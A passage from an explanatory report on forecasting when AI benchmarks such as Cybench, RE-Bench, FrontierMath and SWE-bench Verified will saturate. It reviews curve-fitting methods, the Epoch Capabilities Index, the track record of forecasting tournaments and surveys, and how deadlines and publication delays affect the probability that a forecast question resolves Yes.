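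On Cybench, the score passed 90% about ten months before the median forecast date and two months before the start of the 95% range. A 95% range should rarely miss. Bootstrapping measures how much a forecast depends on which models are in the data. The range understates the true uncertainty because bootstrapping doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, that the ceiling is below 100%, or that developers find a better way to train models.

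The RE-Bench range contained the outcome, but it is nearly eight years wide because eight models provide little evidence about a trend.

A one-step forecast of RE-Bench came closer, mainly because it used better scores. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) fitted a logistic curve to the record scores by date. They allowed each model 16 hours per task and counted the best of several attempts. The curve reached 1.5, which they chose as the saturation level, during 2026. They argued that the data behind the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues probably made it too conservative. The record score did pass 1 about a year before that forecast's median date.

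RE-Bench forecasts also show how much a one-step fit can depend on the assumed ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues used a ceiling of 1.67, while Lifland and Jurkovic used values centred on 2.0. Raising the score from 1.0 to 1.5 requires a gain of 1.78 log-odds with a ceiling of 1.67, but only 1.10 with a ceiling of 2.0. Lifland and Jurkovic found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved their forecast date by about half a year.

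### Forecasting with the Epoch Capabilities Index

A principal component is hard to calculate when many scores are missing, and few models have taken all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem. It uses the common scale of Ho and colleagues. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, the predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

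The researchers estimated these numbers as follows.

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.
2. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without such an anchor, many different sets of numbers would fit equally well.
3. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the reported ones.
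4. They then plotted the capability of record-setting models against release date and fitted a straight line.

The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, because results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. It uses dates only in the last step, so the straight-line rise in capability over time was not built into the scores. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI uses the same method but a scale with larger numbers.

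Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 3, and the best model has a capability of 2.65. Its predicted score is σ(3 × −0.25), or 32%. A score of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, which requires a capability of 2.9 + 2.20/3 = 3.63. If the best capability rises by 0.55 units a year, it will reach that level in about 21 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months until 90% |
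|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Capability rises by 0.67 units a year | 18 |
| Capability rises by 0.45 units a year | 26 |
| Difficulty is 2.7 instead of 2.9 | 17 |
| Slope is 2 instead of 3 | 29 |

Modest errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty or slope affect a forecast about as much as the whole 95% range for the pace of progress. Difficulty and slope are both hard to estimate for a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts based on these estimates will tend to put saturation too late.

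The single capability number also fits some benchmarks better than others. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, which Ho and colleagues take as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. An index averaged over many subjects can therefore miss how one developer's specialisation affects the frontier score.

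Ho and colleagues suggest forecasts from the index could be most useful for benchmarks with few scores. When models' strengths differ by subject, they say it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores. A forecaster with ten or more dated records on a benchmark can use both methods and treat the difference between the two predicted saturation dates as part of the uncertainty.

### What an index of 169 implied for FrontierMath

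In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of this kind on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The top ECI score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly on the existing trend. She calculated that an ECI score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but she expected the actual score to be nearer 80% because progress would probably slow as the benchmark approached saturation.

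The index has stayed close to her forecast. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. FrontierMath scores rose faster. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 87% in June, when the top index score was no higher than 167. Lowering the estimate from 85% to 80% therefore made the forecast worse.

This only weakly supports converting the index into a score, because Cotra's 85% referred to the problems before Epoch AI's June correction. Errors affected 43% of those problems, so probably no model could have scored 85%. The conversion assumes that a sufficiently capable model scores 100%, so it doesn't account for faulty problems unless the forecaster sets a lower maximum.

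### Does the shape of the curve matter?

All these methods rely on a logistic curve, and a more flexible one might predict better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their estimates of the score that only the top 2% of openly available models exceed. They fitted four kinds of curve to one period and checked them on the next, repeating this for three pairs of periods.

If a curve is right, 98% of the newer models should score below it. The table shows how far the actual share was from 98%, averaged over six benchmarks.

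| Curve | Average miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One constant score, whatever the computation | 3.6 |
| A separate constant for each range of computation | 2.8 |
| A flexible rising curve (I-spline) | 2.4 |
| Logistic curve | 2.2 |

On a second measure of error, the logistic and flexible curves were practically equal. Because the extra flexibility didn't help, a forecaster with few data points has good reason to prefer the simpler logistic curve. The two curves also looked much alike when Zhang and colleagues fitted them to GPQA Diamond scores of leading commercial models.

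The test is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems, because the researchers compared the curves only over amounts of computation that both periods shared, and most periods lasted three months. They were checking whether a curve still held for newer models of a familiar size, which is easier than predicting the scores of larger ones.

The relationship between model size and score can shift over time, even for models of a familiar size. In a related analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast based only on model size would have missed all of this improvement.

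### Predicting scores from a description

Extrapolation requires at least a few scores, so it can't be used for a benchmark that is still in preparation. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could instead predict a model's score on a benchmark from a written description of the tasks and scoring. Their dataset, EvalCast, pairs 2,290 descriptions with GPT-4 or GPT-4o scores from published papers. The researchers removed benchmark names and any results from the descriptions.

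GPT-5 made the best predictions, with an average error of about 15 points. Guessing the overall average every time gave an error of 21 to 23 points. Seven doctoral students who tried 20 descriptions each had an average error of 19.6 points, and GPT-5 did better on the same set.

Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's advantage. Its error was about the same on papers published after its training data ended. The error was also 15 points on 79 results that the researchers collected as soon as the papers appeared.

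A typical error of 15 points in the predicted first score moves the date when a benchmark reaches 90% by about four to seven months, which is small compared with the spread of past lifetimes. This estimate uses the median pace for recent benchmarks, at which the odds of success grow about 5.1-fold a year. At that pace, a benchmark with a first score of 30% reaches 90% after about 22 months. It takes 18 months if the true first score is 45%, and 29 months if it is 15%.

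EvalCast covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how much better current models are. GPT-5 was also better at ranking versions of a task by difficulty than at predicting exact scores, so Park and colleagues recommend using such predictions mainly to decide which benchmarks are worth building.

### When the trend itself changes

Every method described here assumes that the recent pace of progress will continue. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out a new technique that was likely to speed up progress. Most of their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI had just shown with o1 that a model could also improve by doing more computation while answering.

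Most of the results fit that warning. Scores on Cybench, on RE-Bench, and on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness were all higher than forecast. Newer models reason at length without help from the harness, which may explain why a simple one no longer limits their scores much. But the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so test-time computation doesn't make every forecast too low. The best public harnesses may already have provided part of the gain from test-time computation, for example by trying several solutions.

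The capability index reflects test-time computation once models that use it have scores, but it can't anticipate such a change. Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The straight-line forecast was slightly too low over the following year, when every record-setting model was a reasoning model. The researchers chose that starting date to make the test hard, so the small error is encouraging.

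Ho and colleagues fitted the same data with a line that could bend once, which suggested a larger change. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Extending the earlier line from April 2024 to August 2025 would have given a forecast 0.45 units too low. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a forecast of 50% would correspond to an actual score of 79%.

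A change in the pace of progress is hard to detect early because so few models set records. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data and found that it could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. However, it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. A forecaster who revised the assumed pace at every such signal would often be reacting to noise.

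Forecasts of other capability measures face the same problem. Cotra had also predicted the length of the longest programming tasks AI systems would be able to complete by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Her median was 24 hours, up from just under five when she made the forecast. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

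The pace could also fall. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in training computation may slow, which would probably slow capability gains too. Forecasters can allow for both possibilities by repeating the calculation with each pace seen so far. In the earlier example, the benchmark reaches 90% after 17 months at the pace since April 2024, and after 33 months if progress returns to its pace before then.

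## How well have forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for the following June, but the actual score was 50.3%. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer, although the median forecast in the largest survey was still off by 20 points on one benchmark. Several forecasts made since late 2025 have again been too low.

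### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. The contest closed at the end of September, so forecasters made their predictions for June 2022 nine to eleven months ahead.

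| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt wrote at the time seemed surprisingly fast. It passed 50% three years earlier than they expected, with a result published on the day the question closed.

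The forecasters expressed too little uncertainty about MATH and MMLU, and both outcomes fell in the far upper tail of their combined distribution. Hypermind's software contributed by limiting how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. But Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later judged that the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% in 2026.

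These scores also show that MATH and MMLU had passed 50% by June 2022. The table of crossing dates gives later dates for both, based on sparser records.

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and both outcomes fell well inside his range. He slightly overestimated MATH, where the outcome of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly underestimated MMLU, where GPT-4's 86.4% fell at his 66th.

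For MATH, he had listed ways researchers might improve the score, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how many points each could add. For his median forecast, he assumed that only some of these improvements would happen, but most did. He also forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data of every kind, which raises scores further.

The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions, did about as well as Steinhardt's. Hypermind's forecasters did worse. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022, and the outcome again fell far outside their distribution, though their MATH forecast was good. Two benchmarks are too few to establish which group was more skilled.

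### Two larger tournaments

Metaculus had meanwhile run a much larger set of AI questions, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had a clear outcome by June 2023. To measure bias, he recorded the percentile where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100.

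Across all 69 questions, forecasters' overestimates and underestimates balanced out. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and of AI publications. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would therefore have made the other forecasts worse.

The tournament's forecasts were also not very informative. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this kind, where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work, despite the prize money. Accuracy was no worse for forecasts made about two years ahead than for those made less than a year ahead, and it didn't improve with the number of forecasters. He also found that the largest misses weren't cases in which a new paper changed the outcome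 at the last moment.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

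Four of those concerned AI capabilities. The next table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
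| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the benchmark figures are the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were too pessimistic about progress, and the superforecasters were much more so. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although a model reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. They probably hadn't heard of that result, since they raised their forecasts in later rounds.

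The experts' advantage was specific to AI. Across all resolved questions, which also covered energy, carbon capture and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A strong general forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast benchmark scores.

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that repeats the latest value and one that extends the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

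This result doesn't carry over directly to benchmarks. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so assuming no change would usually be a poor forecast. Extending the trend is a stronger baseline, and a forecaster should have a specific reason for departing from it.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

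The most detailed test so far is a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents were self-selected, and most came through the organisers' newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

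Each respondent gave a median forecast of the best score as of 31 December 2025, and the table shows the median of those forecasts. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, so three benchmarks have two starting scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
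| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's root-mean-square error was 12 points. Using the latest scores, including o3's, as the forecasts would have given an error of 35 points. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench alone, the survey's error was 15 points, slightly worse than the 12 points for the statistical forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues.

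The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was close to the outcome partly because it combined two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30 points too low, and later forecasts had a median about 10 points too high, which puts the two medians near 10% and 50%. o3's score of 24% had exceeded the earlier group's median a year before the deadline.

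Respondents who saw the o3 result may have read too much into it. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in those. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey also expected too high a score. In May 2025 he expected clearly more than 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks these levels are a poor guide to which problems a model can solve.

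The error in the OSWorld forecast grew from 6 points to nearly 13 when Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers change its tasks continuously, and a major update in July 2025 altered most of them. Some respondents had expected slow progress because the tasks seemed to require vision, a weakness of language models, but Epoch AI notes that a model can do much of the work without using the graphical interface.

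About a third of respondents also gave an optional 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of these intervals for RE-Bench and for SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%.

That is close to the ideal, and much better than the 2021 contest. But everyone forecast the same five outcomes, so the hundreds of intervals amount to only five tests. The people who entered a range may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

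Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Several members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting rapid progress, ranked high among the 413 people on the leaderboard, and the best of those who gave their names came 10th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the members' worst results came from forecasting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified in one case and on RE-Bench in two.

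### Why the survey missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, so the 20-point miss amounts to eight tasks. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Many respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would attract scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

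A third cause was that respondents were given a starting score that was too low. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The effect of this error is easy to estimate in log-odds.

1. A score of 35% has log-odds of −0.62, and the median forecast of 62% has log-odds of 0.49, so respondents expected a gain of 1.11.
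2. A score of 45% has log-odds of −0.20.
3. The same gain from there gives 0.91, which is a score of 71%.

If respondents had seen the correct starting score and expected the same gain, their forecast would have been 11 points too low instead of 20. The outdated score may explain nearly half of the error. This assumes that respondents made their forecasts by adding an expected gain to the stated score, which some of them probably didn't.

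On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents thought programming tasks were especially well suited to reasoning models. Others pointed out that developers optimise their models for this benchmark. A third group noted that the score was already 72% and argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Their forecasts were near 90%, roughly where they thought the benchmark would saturate.

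The steep-curve argument applies best around the middle of the scale. On a logistic curve, a score rises about a fifth more slowly at 72% than at 50%. A forecaster who expects a score to keep rising at its mid-range speed until it reaches 90% will predict too early a date.

The 72% was also a doubtful starting point. Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept o3's 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the survey's rules allowed only one. The best score from single attempts was about 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 log-odds, and the same gain from 62% leads to 83%, only two points above the outcome. However, some respondents reasoned from 55%, the figure in the survey before an update, and their forecasts should have pulled the median down.

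Both misses thus stem from inaccurate starting scores, which were too low on Cybench and, in many cases, too high on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents might have improved their forecasts more by checking who measured the current record, and under which rules, than by developing a better theory of AI progress.

Epoch AI considers the respondents' arguments about SWE-bench Verified broadly right and thinks the overshoot might be due to chance. Later results support that view, since Anthropic's 93.9% in April 2026 took the record past 88% about three months after the deadline. Errors of 7 points and of three months on a one-year forecast both look modest, but they would have led to the wrong answer on whether the record would reach 85% by 31 December.

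### Forecasts made since late 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of 339 experts every month since June 2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

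The test is very small, though. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The standard error on a score of 33% is therefore about 12 percentage points. Members of the panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

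The panel was also cautious about FrontierMath. In its first three surveys, only 23% of experts predicted that the benchmark would saturate by the end of 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated Tier 4, its hardest part. Some expert forecasts have been less cautious. METR (2025) reports that many of the experts and superforecasters in a separate study already expected RE-Bench to saturate by 2027.

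In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

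By the time the survey closed, models had therefore passed the public's median forecast and made more than four-fifths of the gain that experts expected by December. The expert median will be too low if any model adds another 20 minutes before the end of the year.

Even forecasters with strong records could be wrong. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon soon looked too low.

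The panel has also forecast when AI systems will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes that result but argues that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because its business is superforecasting.

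AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover benchmark scores, developers' revenues, how much AI helps people with their work, and public opinion. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on at least two of the same questions. Their prices give some idea of expectations at the time, although they aren't the survey's medians.

In February, the Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* showed these prices.

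| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% |
| 50–60% | 23% |
| 60–70% | 26% |
| 70–80% | 22% |
| 80–90% | 9% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

Traders' median forecast was about 64%, and they gave a 4% chance to the top range, which includes GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. Epoch AI's correction of the problems in June may explain most of the surprise. Traders had given a 61% chance to scores of 60% or more, which was if anything too optimistic for the original Tier 4, because its estimated ceiling was 62%. But the market's rules said that an updated version of comparable difficulty would count, so traders should have allowed for a correction that raised scores.

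The correction may have made an older forecast turn out right. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *By when will AI score ≥ 80% on FrontierMath* gave 2026 a 41% chance of being the year a model reached 80%, the highest of any year. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 problems in June 2026, but models probably couldn't have scored that high on the original ones.

The other question is how fast METR's time horizon will double. In March, prices in Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months, with an 18% chance of less than three months. The answer won't be known until after the end of the year.

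### Do errors depend on the distance from the ceiling?

The next table lists the forecasts for which a starting score is on record, along with a small one from Metaculus. In February 2025, 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and their median forecast was 65.7%. Groups this small can produce very different medians. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the median was 14% when only five people had forecast.

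| Forecast | Starting score | Median | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 too low | 1.94 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | about 7% | 14% | at least 33% | at least 19 too low | at least 1.1 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 too low | 0.03 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 24% | 65.7% | 40.7% | 25 too high | 1.03 |
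| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low | 0.57 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% to 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high | 0.55 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 too low | 0.88 |

Five of the six forecasts that started below 50% were too low, one of them by a trivial amount. The clearest overestimate by a large group was for SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was close to the ceiling. This fits the idea that people underestimate progress on a benchmark that looks hard, then expect it to saturate too soon once scores are high.

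But very few cases support the second half of that idea. Of the two forecasts that started above 50%, one was too high and the other too low. In the 2022 tournament, when the record on MATH was near 50%, domain experts predicted about 80% for 2024, which was also too low. The cases aren't independent either, because the five rows for the end of 2025 depend on the same generation of models.

The median Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was 65.7%, and the outcome was 40.7%. This looks like an exception in the other direction, a large overestimate far from the ceiling, but the ceiling may have been lower than anyone knew. If it was about 57% for the original Tiers 1–3, the forecast was unattainable and the outcome was already more than two-thirds of the ceiling.

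Part of the pattern also comes from measuring errors in percentage points. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but far more than 12 points too high, while a forecast of 14% has little room to be too high. Log-odds remove this limit. On that scale, the error on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same size as the error on OSWorld, although it was only about half as large in percentage points.

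When these forecasts were made, none of the benchmarks had a score above 80%, the range where most questions about saturation arise. The record gives forecasters some reason to raise a first guess for a benchmark at 30%, but it doesn't justify adjusting one in either direction for a benchmark at 85%.

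## What goes wrong when the question has a fixed deadline?

A forecaster can predict the trend in scores almost exactly and still give a poor probability that a score will reach a threshold by a fixed deadline, because an error of a few weeks can put the predicted date on the wrong side of the deadline. The answer also depends on when someone publishes the score, which test conditions count, and whether anyone still runs the benchmark in its original form.

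When Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%, and the benchmark's creators called it plausible that models could exceed 50% by the end of that year. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the record on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%. By then, models had made 97% of the gain from 8.3% to 50%, measured in log-odds. They had passed 50% by 7 April, when Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. On these figures, a forecast that models would pass 50% on 31 December 2025 would have been 6 to 14 weeks too early. That is a small error for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but the question "Will a model exceed 50% by the end of 2025?" would have resolved No.

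### From a crossing date to a probability

For a Yes, the crossing date plus the publication delay must fall before the deadline, and the question must still be resolvable as written:

probability of Yes = P(crossing date + delay ≤ deadline) × P(resolvable, given a crossing in time)

The crossing date here is the release date of the first model that can reach the threshold. Suppose the trend puts it two months before the deadline, with a bell-shaped uncertainty that has a standard deviation of four months.

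1. The deadline is 2/4, or 0.5, standard deviations after the expected crossing, which gives a 69% chance of crossing in time.
2. If publication takes another month, the margin shrinks to 1/4, or 0.25, standard deviations, and the chance falls to 60%.
3. If there is a 5% risk that the question can't resolve as written, the chance is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions, keeping the one-month delay and the 5% risk.

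| Expected crossing | Standard deviation | Crossing in time | After the delay | After the resolution risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the deadline | 2 months | 84% | 69% | 66% |
| 2 months before | 4 months | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| 2 months before | 8 months | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 6 months before | 4 months | 93% | 89% | 85% |
| 2 months after | 4 months | 31% | 23% | 22% |

A month's delay matters most when the forecaster is confident. It lowers the probability of meeting the deadline by 15 percentage points when the forecast's standard deviation is two months, but by only 5 points when it is eight. Even a standard deviation of four months implies a fairly confident forecast. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% range for when SWE-bench Verified would reach a score of 90%, and that range was 23 months wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about six months.

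Subtracting the delay is correct only if the trend uses release dates, as Vals AI's series does. A trend fitted to publication dates already includes the delay, so subtracting it again would make the forecast too low.

The last step, multiplying by 0.95, assumes that the question resolves No when resolution fails. If the platform cancels such questions without scoring them, the forecaster should stop at 60%.

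### Waiting for a published score

The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on 30 June 2022, apparently by coincidence the day Steinhardt's forecasts resolved. A question asking whether the score would reach 50% by that date would have resolved Yes, but a day's delay would have made it No. The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster who gave 5% would have scored 0.90 for the Yes and 0.0025 for the No. A single result of this kind is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

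Delays in publishing benchmark results vary greatly. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model. Claude Fable 5 had a FrontierMath score in June 2026, but Willison noted in early September that it still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3. Some leaderboards add results in batches. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes the official SWE-bench leaderboard as rarely updated, although its maintainers had just tested the current generation of models in one full run.

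An average delay can hide this variation. Suppose the maintainer publishes a score immediately in 60% of cases, after three months in 30%, and never in 10%. The average delay for published scores is one month, as in the earlier example. But the chance that a crossing is published before the deadline is 0.6 × 69% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 54%, instead of 60%.

The delay also depends on whose score counts. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% three months before independent scores exceeded 90%. A question about reaching 90% by 30 June 2026 would therefore have resolved Yes if it accepted developers' own scores and No if it required independent ones.

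### Waiting for a release

A bell-shaped forecast spreads the chance that a score will cross the threshold smoothly over months, but most of that chance may depend on a single model launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. No one could have predicted that decision from earlier benchmark scores.

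Suppose a developer plans to release a strong model a month before the deadline. A forecaster gives the model an 80% chance of appearing on time and a 70% chance of reaching the threshold if it does. If the model is late or falls short, the forecaster gives all other models together a 10% chance of reaching the threshold by the deadline. The total chance is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.10, or about 60%. If the developer then postpones the launch past the deadline, the chance falls to 10%, although the trend in scores hasn't changed.

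Companies can release a model in stages. On 3 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access over the following days. If a question requires a publicly available model and closes that week, the forecaster needs to know which stage counts. A rule requiring public access would also exclude the 93.9% score from Claude Mythos Preview, which was unreleased at the time.

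### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, and players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score for each completed level is based on the squared ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the system's, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that fails only the last level of a five-level game can score at most 67%.

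ARC Prize originally planned to keep specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes trials in which one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such gains came from human effort on particular games and would not carry over to new ones.

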